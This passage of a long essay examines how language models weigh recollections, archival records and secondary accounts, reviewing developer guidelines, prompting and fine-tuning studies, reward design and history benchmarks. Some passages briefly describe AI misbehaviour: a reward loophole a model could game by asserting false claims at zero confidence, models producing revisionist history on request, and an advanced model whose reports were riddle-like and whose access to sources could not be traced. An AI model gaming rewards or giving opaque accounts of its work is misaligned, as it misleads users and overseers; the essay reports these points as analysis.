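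People misunderstood archives long before chatbots, but Finn and Khosrowi argue that the assistants make the misunderstanding worse, since they make more mistakes than an expert and it is harder to see how they reached an answer. This is plausible, but their evidence consists mainly of marketing and public comments. They didn't measure how often the assistants were wrong or whether users came away with false beliefs.

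Finn and Khosrowi also see benefits in using an assistant to search archives. It can find documents on a common theme that share no keywords or catalogue tags, and it lets people without training ask questions in ordinary language. Some of its answers warn that the documents may be biased. Finn and Khosrowi suggest that archives keep finding documents separate from interpreting them, state how much material the assistant searches, and call its output a "document synthesis" instead of an answer.

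The size of the searchable collection matters most when an assistant finds nothing. If Archibot's 75,000 files were a random sample of the 1.5 million, any one record would have a 5% chance of being among them. Finding nothing would then have a likelihood ratio of at least 0.95, which is almost no evidence that the record doesn't exist. The files aren't a random sample, so the true figure will vary by subject. But it would be more accurate for the assistant to answer "I found no mention of this in the 75,000 files I can search" than to claim that the archives contain no mention of it.

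## How models can be trained to weigh accounts

An archive assistant will not disclose how few files it can search unless its developers have trained or instructed it to. Two leading companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Both documents cover doubtful sources but give much less guidance on how to weigh them.

### What developers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude for "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning," even where this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. Under that principle, a model in July 1912 could have doubted the British inquiry's finding that the Titanic sank in one piece. The constitution also treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a failure of honesty. "Some say the ship broke and some say it didn't" would be such an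 answer today. For documents and search results, the constitution recommends "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites."

Under the constitution, Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then the businesses that build products on Claude, then users. But this ranking is mainly about whose instructions to follow. Any instructions in a pasted newspaper article count only as information, yet the article can be much better evidence than the user about when Luigi Trastulli died in Terni. A model that confused trust in instructions with trust in evidence would defer to the user even when the article was more reliable.

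OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar chain of command. OpenAI reorganized the document around five values on October 29, 2026, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about the model's knowledge, actions and uncertainty. An August revision, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the one in a question about why the police killed Trastulli in 1953.

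Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution. The contrast matters less than it might for conflicting accounts, because neither "be honest about uncertainty" nor "be a good judge of evidence" specifies how much a memoir should change an answer. Both companies also acknowledge that their models may not live up to these documents. OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). The online edition of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that Claude's behavior might not always match the constitution's ideals.

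### Changing the prompt

The easiest remedy is to add text to the model's input. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the problem described earlier, in which models could name the source with the better record but didn't use that information when choosing between two claims. They reran their 500 fictional scenarios with three Qwen models and four kinds of added text. The first was irrelevant filler of matching length, to check whether a longer prompt alone explained any improvement. The second restated in prose the facts about each source, its record, and where its report came from. The third set out the same facts as a ledger, organized by source. The fourth added a general rule for weighing evidence to the ledger, without indicating which answer to choose.

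The table shows each model's history effect, the measure described earlier, on which 100 points means always following the better record.

| Added text | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant filler | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Same facts in a ledger | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and weighting rule | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Turning the prose into a ledger did not reliably change these scores, but adding the rule raised them by 39.2 and 47.2 points. Both models already had the facts, and the restatement added no new information, so they had mostly lacked a reason to use those facts.

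The smaller Qwen3.5-9B never scored above 0.6, but the rule made it respond more to whether two reports had separate origins (58.2 points, up from 36.2). In Qwen3.5-27B, the rule reduced the influence of when events happened by 11.8 points, although that influence stayed above its original level. A prompt that makes a model attend more to one consideration can make it attend less to another.

The filler, which contained no evidence, reduced the two larger models' sensitivity to the order of the reports by more than half, from 41.8 to 16.0 points in one and from 26.7 to 11.7 in the other. Without that comparison, the researchers might have credited the whole improvement to their restated facts.

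Schuster and colleagues used a blunter instruction against repetition bias, telling models to assess the sources behind each answer and adding, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." The instruction helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the preferences the models had shown before the researchers repeated any information.

Pradhan and Goley ran the hardest test of prompting. The models they tested had given an analyst's impossible statistics nearly as much weight as valid ones. A general instruction to evaluate all sources critically did not help. An instruction to verify that each source's statistics were consistent helped Claude Opus 4.5 tell good statistics from bad, but hardly helped the other models. The last prompt listed the exact checks needed, such as whether a confidence interval was too narrow. Pradhan and Goley call this prompt deliberately unrealistic,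 because whoever writes it has to know the flaw in advance.

The table shows the analyst's influence before and after the checklist, on their scale from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted outright).

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.08 → 0.23 |
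| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.01 → 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.10 → 0.28 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.00 → 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.06 → 0.11 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces "blanket skepticism." That fits Opus and Sonnet, which lost a lot of trust in valid evidence, but not GPT-5.4, which lost very little trust in valid statistics, or Qwen and OLMo, which came to trust the analyst more whether the evidence was valid or not. The gap between trust in valid and invalid evidence also widened in all six models, so the checklist did teach them something about which numbers to believe, but it also shifted their overall level of trust in directions that were hard to predict.

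The two studies' results probably differ because the tasks did. Zhang's models needed to use a fact they could already state, whereas Pradhan and Goley's had to do a calculation to notice that a number was impossible, while four people were arguing. A prompt can probably get a model to use what it has already worked out, but seems a poor substitute for working it out. In history, prompting a model to "check who benefits from this account" may therefore help more than prompting it to "check whether this casualty figure is plausible."

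### Telling the model about the source

In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced credibility-aware generation, which attaches a credibility label, such as high or low, to each supplied document and fine-tunes models to take the labels into account. The method works only as well as its labels, and a single label cannot fit a document that is accurate on some points and wrong on others. The US Senate's Titanic report, for example, was right about the lifeboats but wrong about the hull.

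*Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) proposes media background checks, which are short written reports on who owns a publication, who pays for it, what its known biases are, and which fact-checks it has failed. Schlichtkrull took the idea from historians' source criticism, citing Howell and Prevenier's textbook, and was worried because a popular chatbot had denied a war crime after reading Syrian state news.

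Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 background checks on media sources from the volunteer-run website Media Bias/Fact Check and tested whether models could write similar ones. The checks GPT-3.5 wrote using only its training included 22.7% of the facts in the human-written versions, and those it wrote with Google search included 26.1%. The scoring was rough (a human-written check compared with itself scored only 84.1%), but most of the facts were clearly missing. The most common omissions were names, such as the editor's. Models gave better answers to controversial questions when they had background checks alongside their search results, though the test had only 20 questions.

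Those models are long obsolete, and current ones with search tools could presumably write much fuller checks, so the scores are more dated than the idea. Zhang's restated facts are a kind of successor to these checks. They describe each report's record and origin instead of a publisher's reputation, which is closer to what historical work requires. A useful background check on the great-grandmother's letter would cover who kept it, whether she could see the ship from her lifeboat, and what she had read before she wrote it.

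### Fine-tuning against repetition

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so its effect doesn't depend on including the right prompt each time. Schuster and colleagues used fine-tuning to reduce repetition bias, with a method that doesn't require knowing the right answer.

They started with two copies of Gemma-3-4B. One copy, the teacher, stayed fixed. The other, the student, had a small set of extra parameters that training could adjust. Each training example paired two prompts about the same conflict, one showing each source's table once and the other repeating one of the tables. The student's loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, was

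L = 0.2 × D(teacher, plain ‖ student, plain) + 0.8 × D(teacher, plain ‖ student, repeated)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For two possible answers, A and B, with teacher probabilities P and student probabilities Q, it is

D(P ‖ Q) = P(A) log[P(A) ÷ Q(A)] + P(B) log[P(B) ÷ Q(B)]

It is zero when the two agree exactly and grows as they move apart.

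The first term makes the student answer like the teacher when nothing is repeated, so that it keeps its original preferences. The second term compares the student's answer to the repeated prompt with the teacher's answer to the *plain* prompt. The student can reduce this term only by answering as if it had seen the table just once.

Suppose the teacher gives answer A a probability of 70% on the plain prompt, and the student gives it 65%. When the prompt repeats the table for B, the student's probability for A drops to 40%. Using natural logarithms, the student's divergence from the teacher's 70% is 0.006 on the plain prompt and 0.184 with the repetition, so the loss is 0.2 × 0.006 + 0.8 × 0.184 = 0.148. Nearly all of the loss comes from the repetition, so training will mainly correct the student's response to it.

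The researchers trained on 1,500 conflicts about 12 fictional people, places and things, all credited to newspapers or named individuals. They then trained for 200 more steps on the first term alone. Afterward, they tested the student on 361 new subjects, using government agencies and social media users that were absent from training as sources.

| | Original model | After fine-tuning, with a prompt about credibility |
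|---|---|---|
| Shift caused by repetition, government against no source | 45.9 points | 9.55 points |
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Shift caused by repetition, government against social media | 33.2 points | 7.2 points |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |

The first row shows the paper's headline result, a 79.2% reduction. This is an average over seven training runs of one small model, with the fine-tuning and the prompt used together. The carryover to new kinds of source is more impressive because it suggests that the student model learned something about repetition in general.

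The method has two weaknesses for this purpose. First, it trains the student to match the teacher's existing preferences, so a teacher with a crude preference for governments will produce a student with nearly the same preference. Schuster and colleagues write that there is "no perfect, context-free source hierarchy" to align models to. Second, the trained model may give too little weight to real agreement. After training, it responded more similarly to two social media users with separate tables and to one table credited to both. Ignoring the second table would be right if the users had copied from one another, but if they were independent, the model would be discarding evidence, because two typical witnesses with likelihood ratios of 3.5 should together count for 12.25.

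A developer could fix both problems by changing the target. A second report with the same origin as the first would leave the target unchanged, while one with a separate origin would move it by the amount Bayes' rule gives. Someone would then have to supply the likelihood ratios, which weren't needed with the teacher.

Schuster and colleagues point out that in their simple experiment, deleting the duplicate table would also have worked. Repeated accounts are harder to remove from ordinary search results, because retellings differ in wording. The researchers don't know whether their training would carry over to such results.

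### Labeling sources during pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous collection of text. Changing it costs far more than fine-tuning, but most of what a model learns about the past comes from this stage. The simplest change is to put a label, such as the web address, in front of each document.

In the earlier example, the training text gives version A of an event in 90 documents and version B in 10. Without labels, the model's average error can't fall below −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.33. If every document with A is labeled "website" and every document with B is labeled "survivor's letter," the model can bring its error close to zero by learning to predict A after the first label and B after the second. Keeping the two versions apart therefore lowers the model's error in training, and a user could later ask for the version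 in the letters. Labels for citation, discussed in the previous section, rely on the same effect.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Tianyu Gao and colleagues put web addresses in front of training documents, then left them off for the last part of training so that the model could also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched an ordinarily trained one while using 33% less text. Adding an address to the prompt could also steer the model. For example, factquizmaster.com improved its answers to general knowledge questions, although the researchers had invented the address and it did not appear in the training text. The model was evidently responding to what the words in the address suggested. This is worrying for anyone who wants labels to indicate reliability, because a propagandist can register a respectable-sounding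 address.

Labels keep versions apart, but a model must also learn which labels to trust. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether models could do this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023). They replaced famous people's names with made-up aliases and fine-tuned models on statements about who each alias stood for. Each statement carried one of two meaningless tags, and only statements with the first tag agreed with other questions and answers in the training text. The researchers then trained the models on new aliases, using only tagged statements. The models absorbed the new statements more readily when they had the first tag, which showed that they had learned which tag was more reliable without being told what either meant.

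The experiment used fine-tuning with invented aliases, but pretraining offers the same kind of evidence on a much larger scale. In the experiment, the model learned to trust a tag when the statements carrying it agreed with the rest of the training text, and that text can be wrong. In the training data of a model trained in 1984, a survivor who correctly said the Titanic broke in two would have disagreed with most of the books. The model would have learned to treat letters like hers as unreliable, on other subjects as well.

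Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found a related effect in *Physics of Language Models* (2024). When junk made up most of the training text, labeling documents with their domain names helped models store the useful facts. In their experiments, though, the useful facts appeared often and the junk facts rarely recurred, whereas an archive contains many true facts that appear only once.

### Rewarding honest confidence

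In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so what the model learns depends on what the program rewards.

Some recent training methods reward the wrong behavior for weighing conflicting accounts. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to answer from the documents they receive. This suits a contract summary, but a model trained only this way would wrongly report that the Titanic sank intact if given the British inquiry's findings. *Knowledgeable-R1* (2025) also trains models to use what they already learned in training when a document is misleading. Both treat the problem as a choice between the document and the model's memory, and neither gives partial credit for an answer hedged with "probably."

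A scoring rule can give that credit. Suppose a model states a confidence *q* that a claim is true. Let *y* be 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score, turned into a reward, is

reward = 1 − (*q* − *y*)²

If the claim really has a probability *p* of being true, given the evidence, the average reward is

1 − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²

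The model controls only the last term, which is smallest when *q* = *p*. It therefore scores highest by stating exactly the confidence the evidence supports. Any rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

In an earlier example, a steelworker had a 69% chance of being right that the police charged first. The table shows the average reward a model would get for agreeing with him at different levels of confidence, *q*. The "linear" reward is *q* if the claim is true and 1 − *q* if it is false.

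| Stated confidence | Reward for being right or wrong | Linear reward | Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 69% | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A reward based only on whether the model's answer is right or wrong doesn't depend on its stated confidence. A linear reward is worse, because it encourages the model to claim certainty. If an answer has a 69% chance of being right, only the Brier reward is highest on average when the model states 69% confidence.

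The error that models minimize in pretraining, −log *p*, is also a proper scoring rule. It rewards accurate probabilities for the next word, so a pretrained model's confidence in a claim tends to track how often writers make it. Reinforcement learning can apply the same rule to the model's probability that the claim is true.

The Brier reward has a loophole if the model also picks the claim. It could say that the Titanic sank in 1850, state a confidence of 0%, and collect full marks. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues close the loophole by paying for correctness as well:

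reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

A model that reports its confidence honestly earns an average reward of *p*². In the steelworker's case, that is 0.48 for answering that the police charged first and 0.10 for answering that they didn't, so the model does best by giving the likelier answer and reporting its confidence honestly. On questions that required combining several documents, models trained with this reward were about as accurate as models rewarded only for right answers, and far better calibrated. The documents were sometimes incomplete, but they weren't conflicting testimony, so this doesn't show that the models learned to discount an interested witness.

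Computing any of these rewards requires knowing *y*. One source of answers is old disputes that later evidence settled, with the later evidence left out of the prompt. Another is invented events, where the designer decides what happened. A third is expert opinion. If seven historians in ten believe a claim and each answer is scored against the opinion of one chosen at random, the model will get the highest average reward by giving the claim a probability of 70%. This calibrates the model to historians' opinions, which is the best available option on many questions, but the model will share their mistakes.

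Human raters are a poorer guide if they reward answers for sounding rigorous. Pradhan and Goley examined the post-training of some models and report that it made the models trust technical-sounding sources more but didn't teach them to check the numbers.

### One training example

The fire, the mill and the people in the example below are invented. The example has two questions because the same accounts should be treated differently for each.

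| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Questions | How many people died in the fire at Calder Mill on March 9, 1931? Was the river door locked? |
| Recollection | Ada Pell, a weaver, interviewed in 1974: "I pushed at the river door and it was locked. Twenty of us never got out." |
| Encyclopedia entry | "Eleven workers died. All the exits were unlocked." The only reference is to the coroner's register. |
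| Archival record | The coroner's register for March 1931 names eleven dead and adds, "The manager states that every door was unlocked." |
| Label: who could know? | The coroner could count the dead, and Pell could not. Pell tried the door. The coroner only wrote down what the manager said about it. |
| Label: who had a motive? | The manager, who might have faced blame for a locked door. |
| Label: which accounts are independent? | Pell and the register. The encyclopedia repeats the register. |
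| Answer to learn | "Eleven people died, according to the coroner, who listed them by name. The river door was probably locked, with a probability of about 79%. A worker who tried it said so, though 43 years later. The only denial comes from the manager, who had reason to make it, and the encyclopedia is repeating him." |

The 79% comes from assumed rates. Suppose that, before anyone speaks, the door is equally likely to have been locked or unlocked. A worker in Pell's position says "locked" 60% of the time if the door was locked and 15% of the time if it wasn't, since a door can jam when a crowd pushes on it. Her likelihood ratio is 4. The manager says "unlocked" 90% of the time if the door was locked and 98% of the time if it wasn't, a ratio of 0.92. The encyclopedia's ratio is 1. The odds that the door was locked are 4 × 0.92 × 1 = 3.7 to 1, a probability of 79%.

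If the story of the locked door had gone around town for decades, Pell would be more likely to tell it whether or not it was true. Raising the chance that she would tell it if it were false from 15% to 30% lowers the answer to 65%. A careful designer would vary such rates across examples so that the model learns how each circumstance matters instead of memorizing one person's guesses.

The labels in the middle rows show a developer which step went wrong. A model might answer "unlocked" because it counted the encyclopedia as a second source or because it gives heavy weight to coroners' accounts, and these two errors need different training.

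### How training can teach a fixed ranking

A model can learn a bad rule even from good examples if the rule gives the right answer often enough. Suppose a developer builds 1,000 examples. In 800 of them, the official record covers a routine fact such as a date, and it is right 98% of the time. In the other 200, the conduct of the institution that kept the record is in question, and the record is right 58% of the time. A model that always trusts the record would be right in 900 of the 1,000 examples.

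One model learns to favor the record every time with 90% confidence, while another learns to distinguish the two kinds of case and assigns 98% confidence to its answers in one kind and 58% in the other.

| Average reward | Always trusts the record | Tells the cases apart |
|---|---|---|
| For right or wrong answers, all examples | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Brier, all examples | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Brier, conduct in question | 0.65 | 0.76 |

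A reward for right answers gives the careful model no advantage, because the record is more likely to be right in both kinds of case and so both models give the same answers. The Brier reward favors the careful model, but by less than 0.03 on average, so training may well produce the simpler rule. The difference is much larger among the 200 cases where it matters, so a developer would benefit from examining them separately.

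Twin examples reduce the reward a model can get by judging accounts only by the type of source. A twin keeps the question and the kinds of source but changes one circumstance that ought to affect the answer. In one twin of the Calder Mill example, the coroner's officer inspects the river door after the fire and reports that it was unlocked. If such an officer reports "unlocked" 10% of the time when the door was locked and 90% of the time when it wasn't, the probability that it was locked falls from 79% to 31%. In another twin, Pell worked on the top floor and only heard about the door from someone whose story nobody can trace. The likelihood ratio for her account is then close to 1, and the probability is about 48%. All three versions include the encyclopedia, the register and the recollection, so a model that judges only by the type of source will give the same answer each time and lose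 reward on at least two.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Model Spec have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. Training examples about conflicting accounts could easily have the same flaw. If the witness was far away, forgetful and bribed, and the record was made promptly by someone with no stake in the matter, a model can't learn from the example which of those facts mattered.

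A developer who worries about official records can also overcorrect. In most of the famous cases, somebody turned out to have been wrong, so training examples drawn from them can overstate how often records are wrong. If records are wrong in half of the training examples but only 5% of the time in real life, the model will start from even odds when it should start from 19 to 1 in the record's favor. It would then doubt the newspapers that dated Trastulli's death to March 1949. Training sets therefore need plenty of ordinary examples in which the record is right, and the target for each twin should be the calculated probability, not an answer chosen so that each side wins equally often.

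## How to test a model's judgment about the past

A developer who has trained a model to weigh accounts has to test it on new cases, but often nobody knows the right answer for a disputed event. Historians still disagree about who shot most of the police officers killed at Haymarket, so a test can't simply mark a model right or wrong on that question.

### Where the right answers can come from

Researchers have four main ways around this problem.

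| Source of the right answer | What a test can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Invented events | How much each circumstance changes the model's answer | Leaves out knowledge of real periods and institutions |
| Expert consensus | Whether the model agrees with historians | Historians may be divided or wrong |
| Exam questions | How the model compares with students | Questions and answers are often online |
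| Disputes settled by later evidence | Whether the model would have been right at the time | The model has usually read how the dispute ended |

The SMeL Test and most other experiments on how models choose between sources used invented material. A designer who invents a riot can move a witness from the front of the crowd to a side street, keep everything else the same, and see how much the model's answer changes.

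Published exams are cheaper than new ones, but a model may have seen them in training. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* found 13.2% of the questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, in one large collection of training text and 28.4% in another.

This problem is worse for settled disputes. The Titanic would make an excellent test if current models hadn't all been trained on text about the wreck. One solution is to use a model trained only on old text. gentic.news reports that a team including the AI researcher Alec Radford trained one, called Talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Talkie could have learned about both inquiries but not about the wreck's discovery in 1985. Its answer would show only how Talkie weighs evidence, so to test a current model, researchers would need a dispute too obscure for it to recognize.

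A test may not measure what its name suggests. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) from leading AI conferences and found that very few of them evaluated models rigorously. In history, the most likely mistake is to treat a test of recall as a test of judgment.

### Five hundred contested events

In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called HistoricalMisinfo from 500 contested events in 45 countries and regions. For each event, they wrote a factual version based on mainstream scholarship and a revisionist version promoted by a government or political movement. One event is the 1957 Kyshtym disaster, when a waste tank exploded and spread radiation across the Urals. In the revisionist version, it was a small industrial accident.

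The researchers asked five medium-sized models about each event in 11 formats, such as a plain question, a textbook chapter and a museum label. They then repeated the requests but explicitly asked for the revisionist version. Three other models judged by majority vote whether each response was closer to the factual version or the revisionist one. The table shows the share of responses that failed.

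| Model | Neutral request | Request for the revisionist version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

Ortu and colleagues call the results in the second column a "systemic robustness failure." These results are a concern for anyone worried about propaganda, but they are weak evidence about a model's judgment. One of the sample requests is for a social media post defending a country against "false accusations." A model could write that post and still answer correctly if then asked what had happened, but the researchers didn't include that follow-up question.

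The first column is more useful. When models failed on neutral requests, they rarely endorsed the revisionist version outright (0.8% to 4.2% of failures). More often they softened the facts, for example by describing a genocide as "population displacement during conflict," or treated two versions as equally good when the evidence favors one (false balance). False balance made up 44.7% of Grok-3-mini's failures, or roughly 5% of all its responses. Some of these may not be real failures, because the category also covers responses that present opposing views when the user has asked for them, and one of the 11 formats asked for debate arguments.

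The failure rate also includes plain mistakes. One model was asked for a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957, but the request didn't name Kyshtym. The model described a dam breach that had drowned nearby villages, which was an invention rather than Soviet revisionism.

No professional historians helped to choose the events, write the two versions or judge the responses. Five people checked the judges' work on 30 responses, and the judges agreed with the human majority 86% of the time. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. The three judges also disagreed about which models best resisted revisionist requests. Two rated GPT-4.1-mini and Grok-3-mini the most resistant, but the third, Gemma, rated them the least resistant. All three found a steep rise for every model, so that result is more reliable than any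 ranking.

HistoricalMisinfo tests what models say from training memory. It gives them no conflicting documents and doesn't ask how sure they are.

### What exam scores hide

Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Historical Time?*, gave eight models the history papers from the 2023 to 2025 *Matura*, the Polish school-leaving exam. Students averaged 44%. The two best models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.6% and 96.2%, and the weakest model did at least as well as 94% of the students.

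One question from 2024 gave two extracts from a chronicle and asked which described later events. Six of the eight models got it wrong every time. The researchers say these models compared what the extracts said but ignored who had written them and in what circumstances, an error they call "source decontextualization." That label is a little harsh here, because the question told candidates to use information from both extracts. But most of the models also failed a question that asked which of three documents was created first, even though they recognized the documents' names.

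The essays show that a model can score highly while defending a doubtful thesis. Some topics stated such a thesis, for example that wars with Turkey contributed most to Poland's decline in the seventeenth century, and a good answer would have argued against it. GPT-5.4 argued for the thesis in two-thirds of its attempts at these topics. Essays averaged 14.68 points out of 15 when they took the wrong side and 14.69 when they took the right one.

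By contrast, models scored poorly on a much harder test. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProHist-Bench, a set of 400 questions that historians wrote about the examinations China used for some 1,300 years to select imperial officials. The historians also wrote 10,891 scoring criteria, about 27 per question. A model's score is the points it earns, minus penalties, divided by the points available. None of the 18 models tested reached 30% on the questions about terms, facts and historical reasoning.

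A score of 28% can reflect omissions rather than errors. An accurate answer that covered eight of 27 equally weighted points would score about 30%, and penalties for errors were rare among the better models. A model, DeepSeek-R1, graded the answers, and its scores correlated fairly well with historians' (0.77). A version of DeepSeek-R1 was also among the models tested, and came second.

The criteria most relevant to conflicting accounts are those for "viewpoint integration." Most models met 2% to 12% of them, and the best met 23%. Gao and colleagues conclude that models are bad at resolving conflicting records, which may be right, but only 97 of the 10,891 criteria tested this. The historians also discarded highly contested questions if they couldn't agree on stable criteria for scoring them. That makes the scoring more consistent but removes many of the cases where judgment matters most.

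About 20 history professors and doctoral students also took the test. The best models were competitive with them on historical reasoning, but did far worse on terms and facts than historians who had reference books. A model that can look things up might close some of that gap.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five history benchmarks and found that performance falls sharply when models can't have seen the questions before, when the subject moves from the West to the rest of the world, and when models have to write an answer instead of choosing one. Hutchinson concludes that models are good at recognizing patterns but that historical reasoning "remains beyond the current capabilities" of the best ones.

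The results of the two exams only partly fit this. Nearly all the models in the Polish study did worse on Polish history than on world history, by as much as 10.8 percentage points, but the gap was negligible for the top two. Models also scored near the ceiling on written answers, so requiring written answers doesn't by itself make scores collapse. However, those exam papers were online, and the marking was much more generous than ProHist-Bench's. Hutchinson's paper came out in March 2026, before the strongest current models, so its conclusion about what models can't do needs to be checked again with those models.

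AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* describes a multiple-choice test with 36,577 questions about whether a past society had some characteristic. The possible answers are present, inferred present, inferred absent and absent, so the experts' labels separate what the evidence shows directly from what the experts infer. A better test could borrow this distinction. The scoring ignores some of it, because a model that answers "present" when the label is "inferred present" loses as many points as one that answers "absent." The two best models listed, both long out of date, scored about 53%.

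### Historians try the newest models

Historians who test models on their own research have reported much stronger results. In January 2025 the historian Benjamin Breen tried GPT-4o, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on manuscripts and research notes. In his Res Obscura article *The leading AI models are now good historians*, he praised the models' transcription and translation but called their new ideas "high level and well-informed, but predictable." At the time, he thought it would take decades for a model to become a better historian than any living person.

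*AI labs need to start funding historical research* (Breen, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra identified a French alchemical text that Isaac Newton had loosely translated into Latin, apparently a new finding. The model also examined a book that the Elizabethan occultist John Dee believed angels had dictated in code, and concluded that the text was almost entirely nonsense syllables.

Breen also discusses a German army message from July 1941, enciphered on an Enigma machine, that had resisted decipherment until Astra broke it. Astra seems to have found an announcement on the website of Frode Weierud, a specialist, about related messages in a German archive. It cited the correct archive files, but Weierud couldn't tell how it had got access to them. The decipherment can be right even if nobody can trace how Astra reached it, but an untraceable claim about a disputed event would be much harder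 to accept.

*GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) describes the most impressive case. Yale owns an anonymous sketchbook of an 1808 journey from Montreal to Fort William, on Lake Superior, and back. Humphries had tried for years to identify the artist. GPT-6.2 Astra took 22 minutes to name Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, a French viscount who had served in the British Army.

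Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) describes how the model attributed a sketchbook to Chabot. A Montreal fur trader's diary recorded that Chabot left for the interior on June 6, 1808, which fit the dates in the sketchbook. Astra then found a footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis that mentioned Chabot's own travel diary, preserved on microfilm, and predicted that this diary would settle the question. Humphries ordered copies. The handwriting and route matched those in the sketchbook, and on June 18 Chabot had written "I made a sketch" and described the view of Fort St. Joseph that appears in it. Another model, Fable 5.2, also named Chabot but didn't find his diary.

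This is close to an ideal test of a historical hypothesis, because the model gave its answer before anyone had checked the decisive document. After the post appeared, Abe Zettek, a curator at Fort William Historical Park, told Humphries that he and a colleague, Shawn Patterson, had independently identified Chabot two years earlier, and that he had later found the diary too. They had used the name in a museum exhibit but hadn't published it or put it online, so Astra is unlikely to have copied them.

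Critics had said the problem wasn't typical of historical research. Zettek's work partly addresses this objection, since a professional had spent time on the same problem. But this is one success, chosen by the person reporting it, and it doesn't show how often Astra would fail on similar problems. The problem also had a single right answer that a document could confirm. Breen considers this the most important condition for success with current models, and many disputes between witnesses and officials don't meet it.

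Other historians remain doubtful. *Generative AI and the Work of History* (Heppler, 2025) argued that generative AI can't understand context or ambiguity and can't produce new knowledge. The sketchbook is strong evidence against the claim about new knowledge, because no published source had named the artist, but it is weaker evidence on ambiguity. Active History's *How Do We Talk about LLMs?* (2026) points out that the newest systems take time to learn and need expensive subscriptions, so the vast majority of historians haven't seen how they work. Some of the disagreement may therefore be between people who have used different models.

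Humphries found that GPT-6.2 Astra's underlying work was reliable, but that it sometimes reported its results in riddle-like sentences that seemed wrong at first and turned out to be technically correct. None of the scores above would reveal this problem. Humphries suspects that it happens when the model has to state a conclusion from incomplete evidence, as historians do most of the time.

### A test of the three kinds of account

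None of these tests measures how well a model weighs a recollection, an archival record and a secondary account of the same event. HistoricalMisinfo checks for false balance but supplies no accounts. The Polish exam supplies sources but doesn't score confidence. The experiments on source choice carefully control how the sources conflict, but most of their questions are about details that need little interpretation.

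A better test could give the model one account of each kind, with its author, its date, and any known details of how it reached the reader. The model would estimate the probability that a stated claim is true, write an answer for an ordinary user, and briefly note who could have known the fact and which accounts share an origin.

Some packets would describe invented events, in twin versions like those suggested for training. Others would cover real disputes that later evidence settled, and would include only material people could have read before that evidence appeared. Researchers would first ask the model about each real dispute without the packet, and drop the case if the model could already state the outcome.

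The model should give a probability before and after each account, so that researchers can work out how much weight it gave that account:

implied likelihood ratio = odds after the account ÷ odds before it

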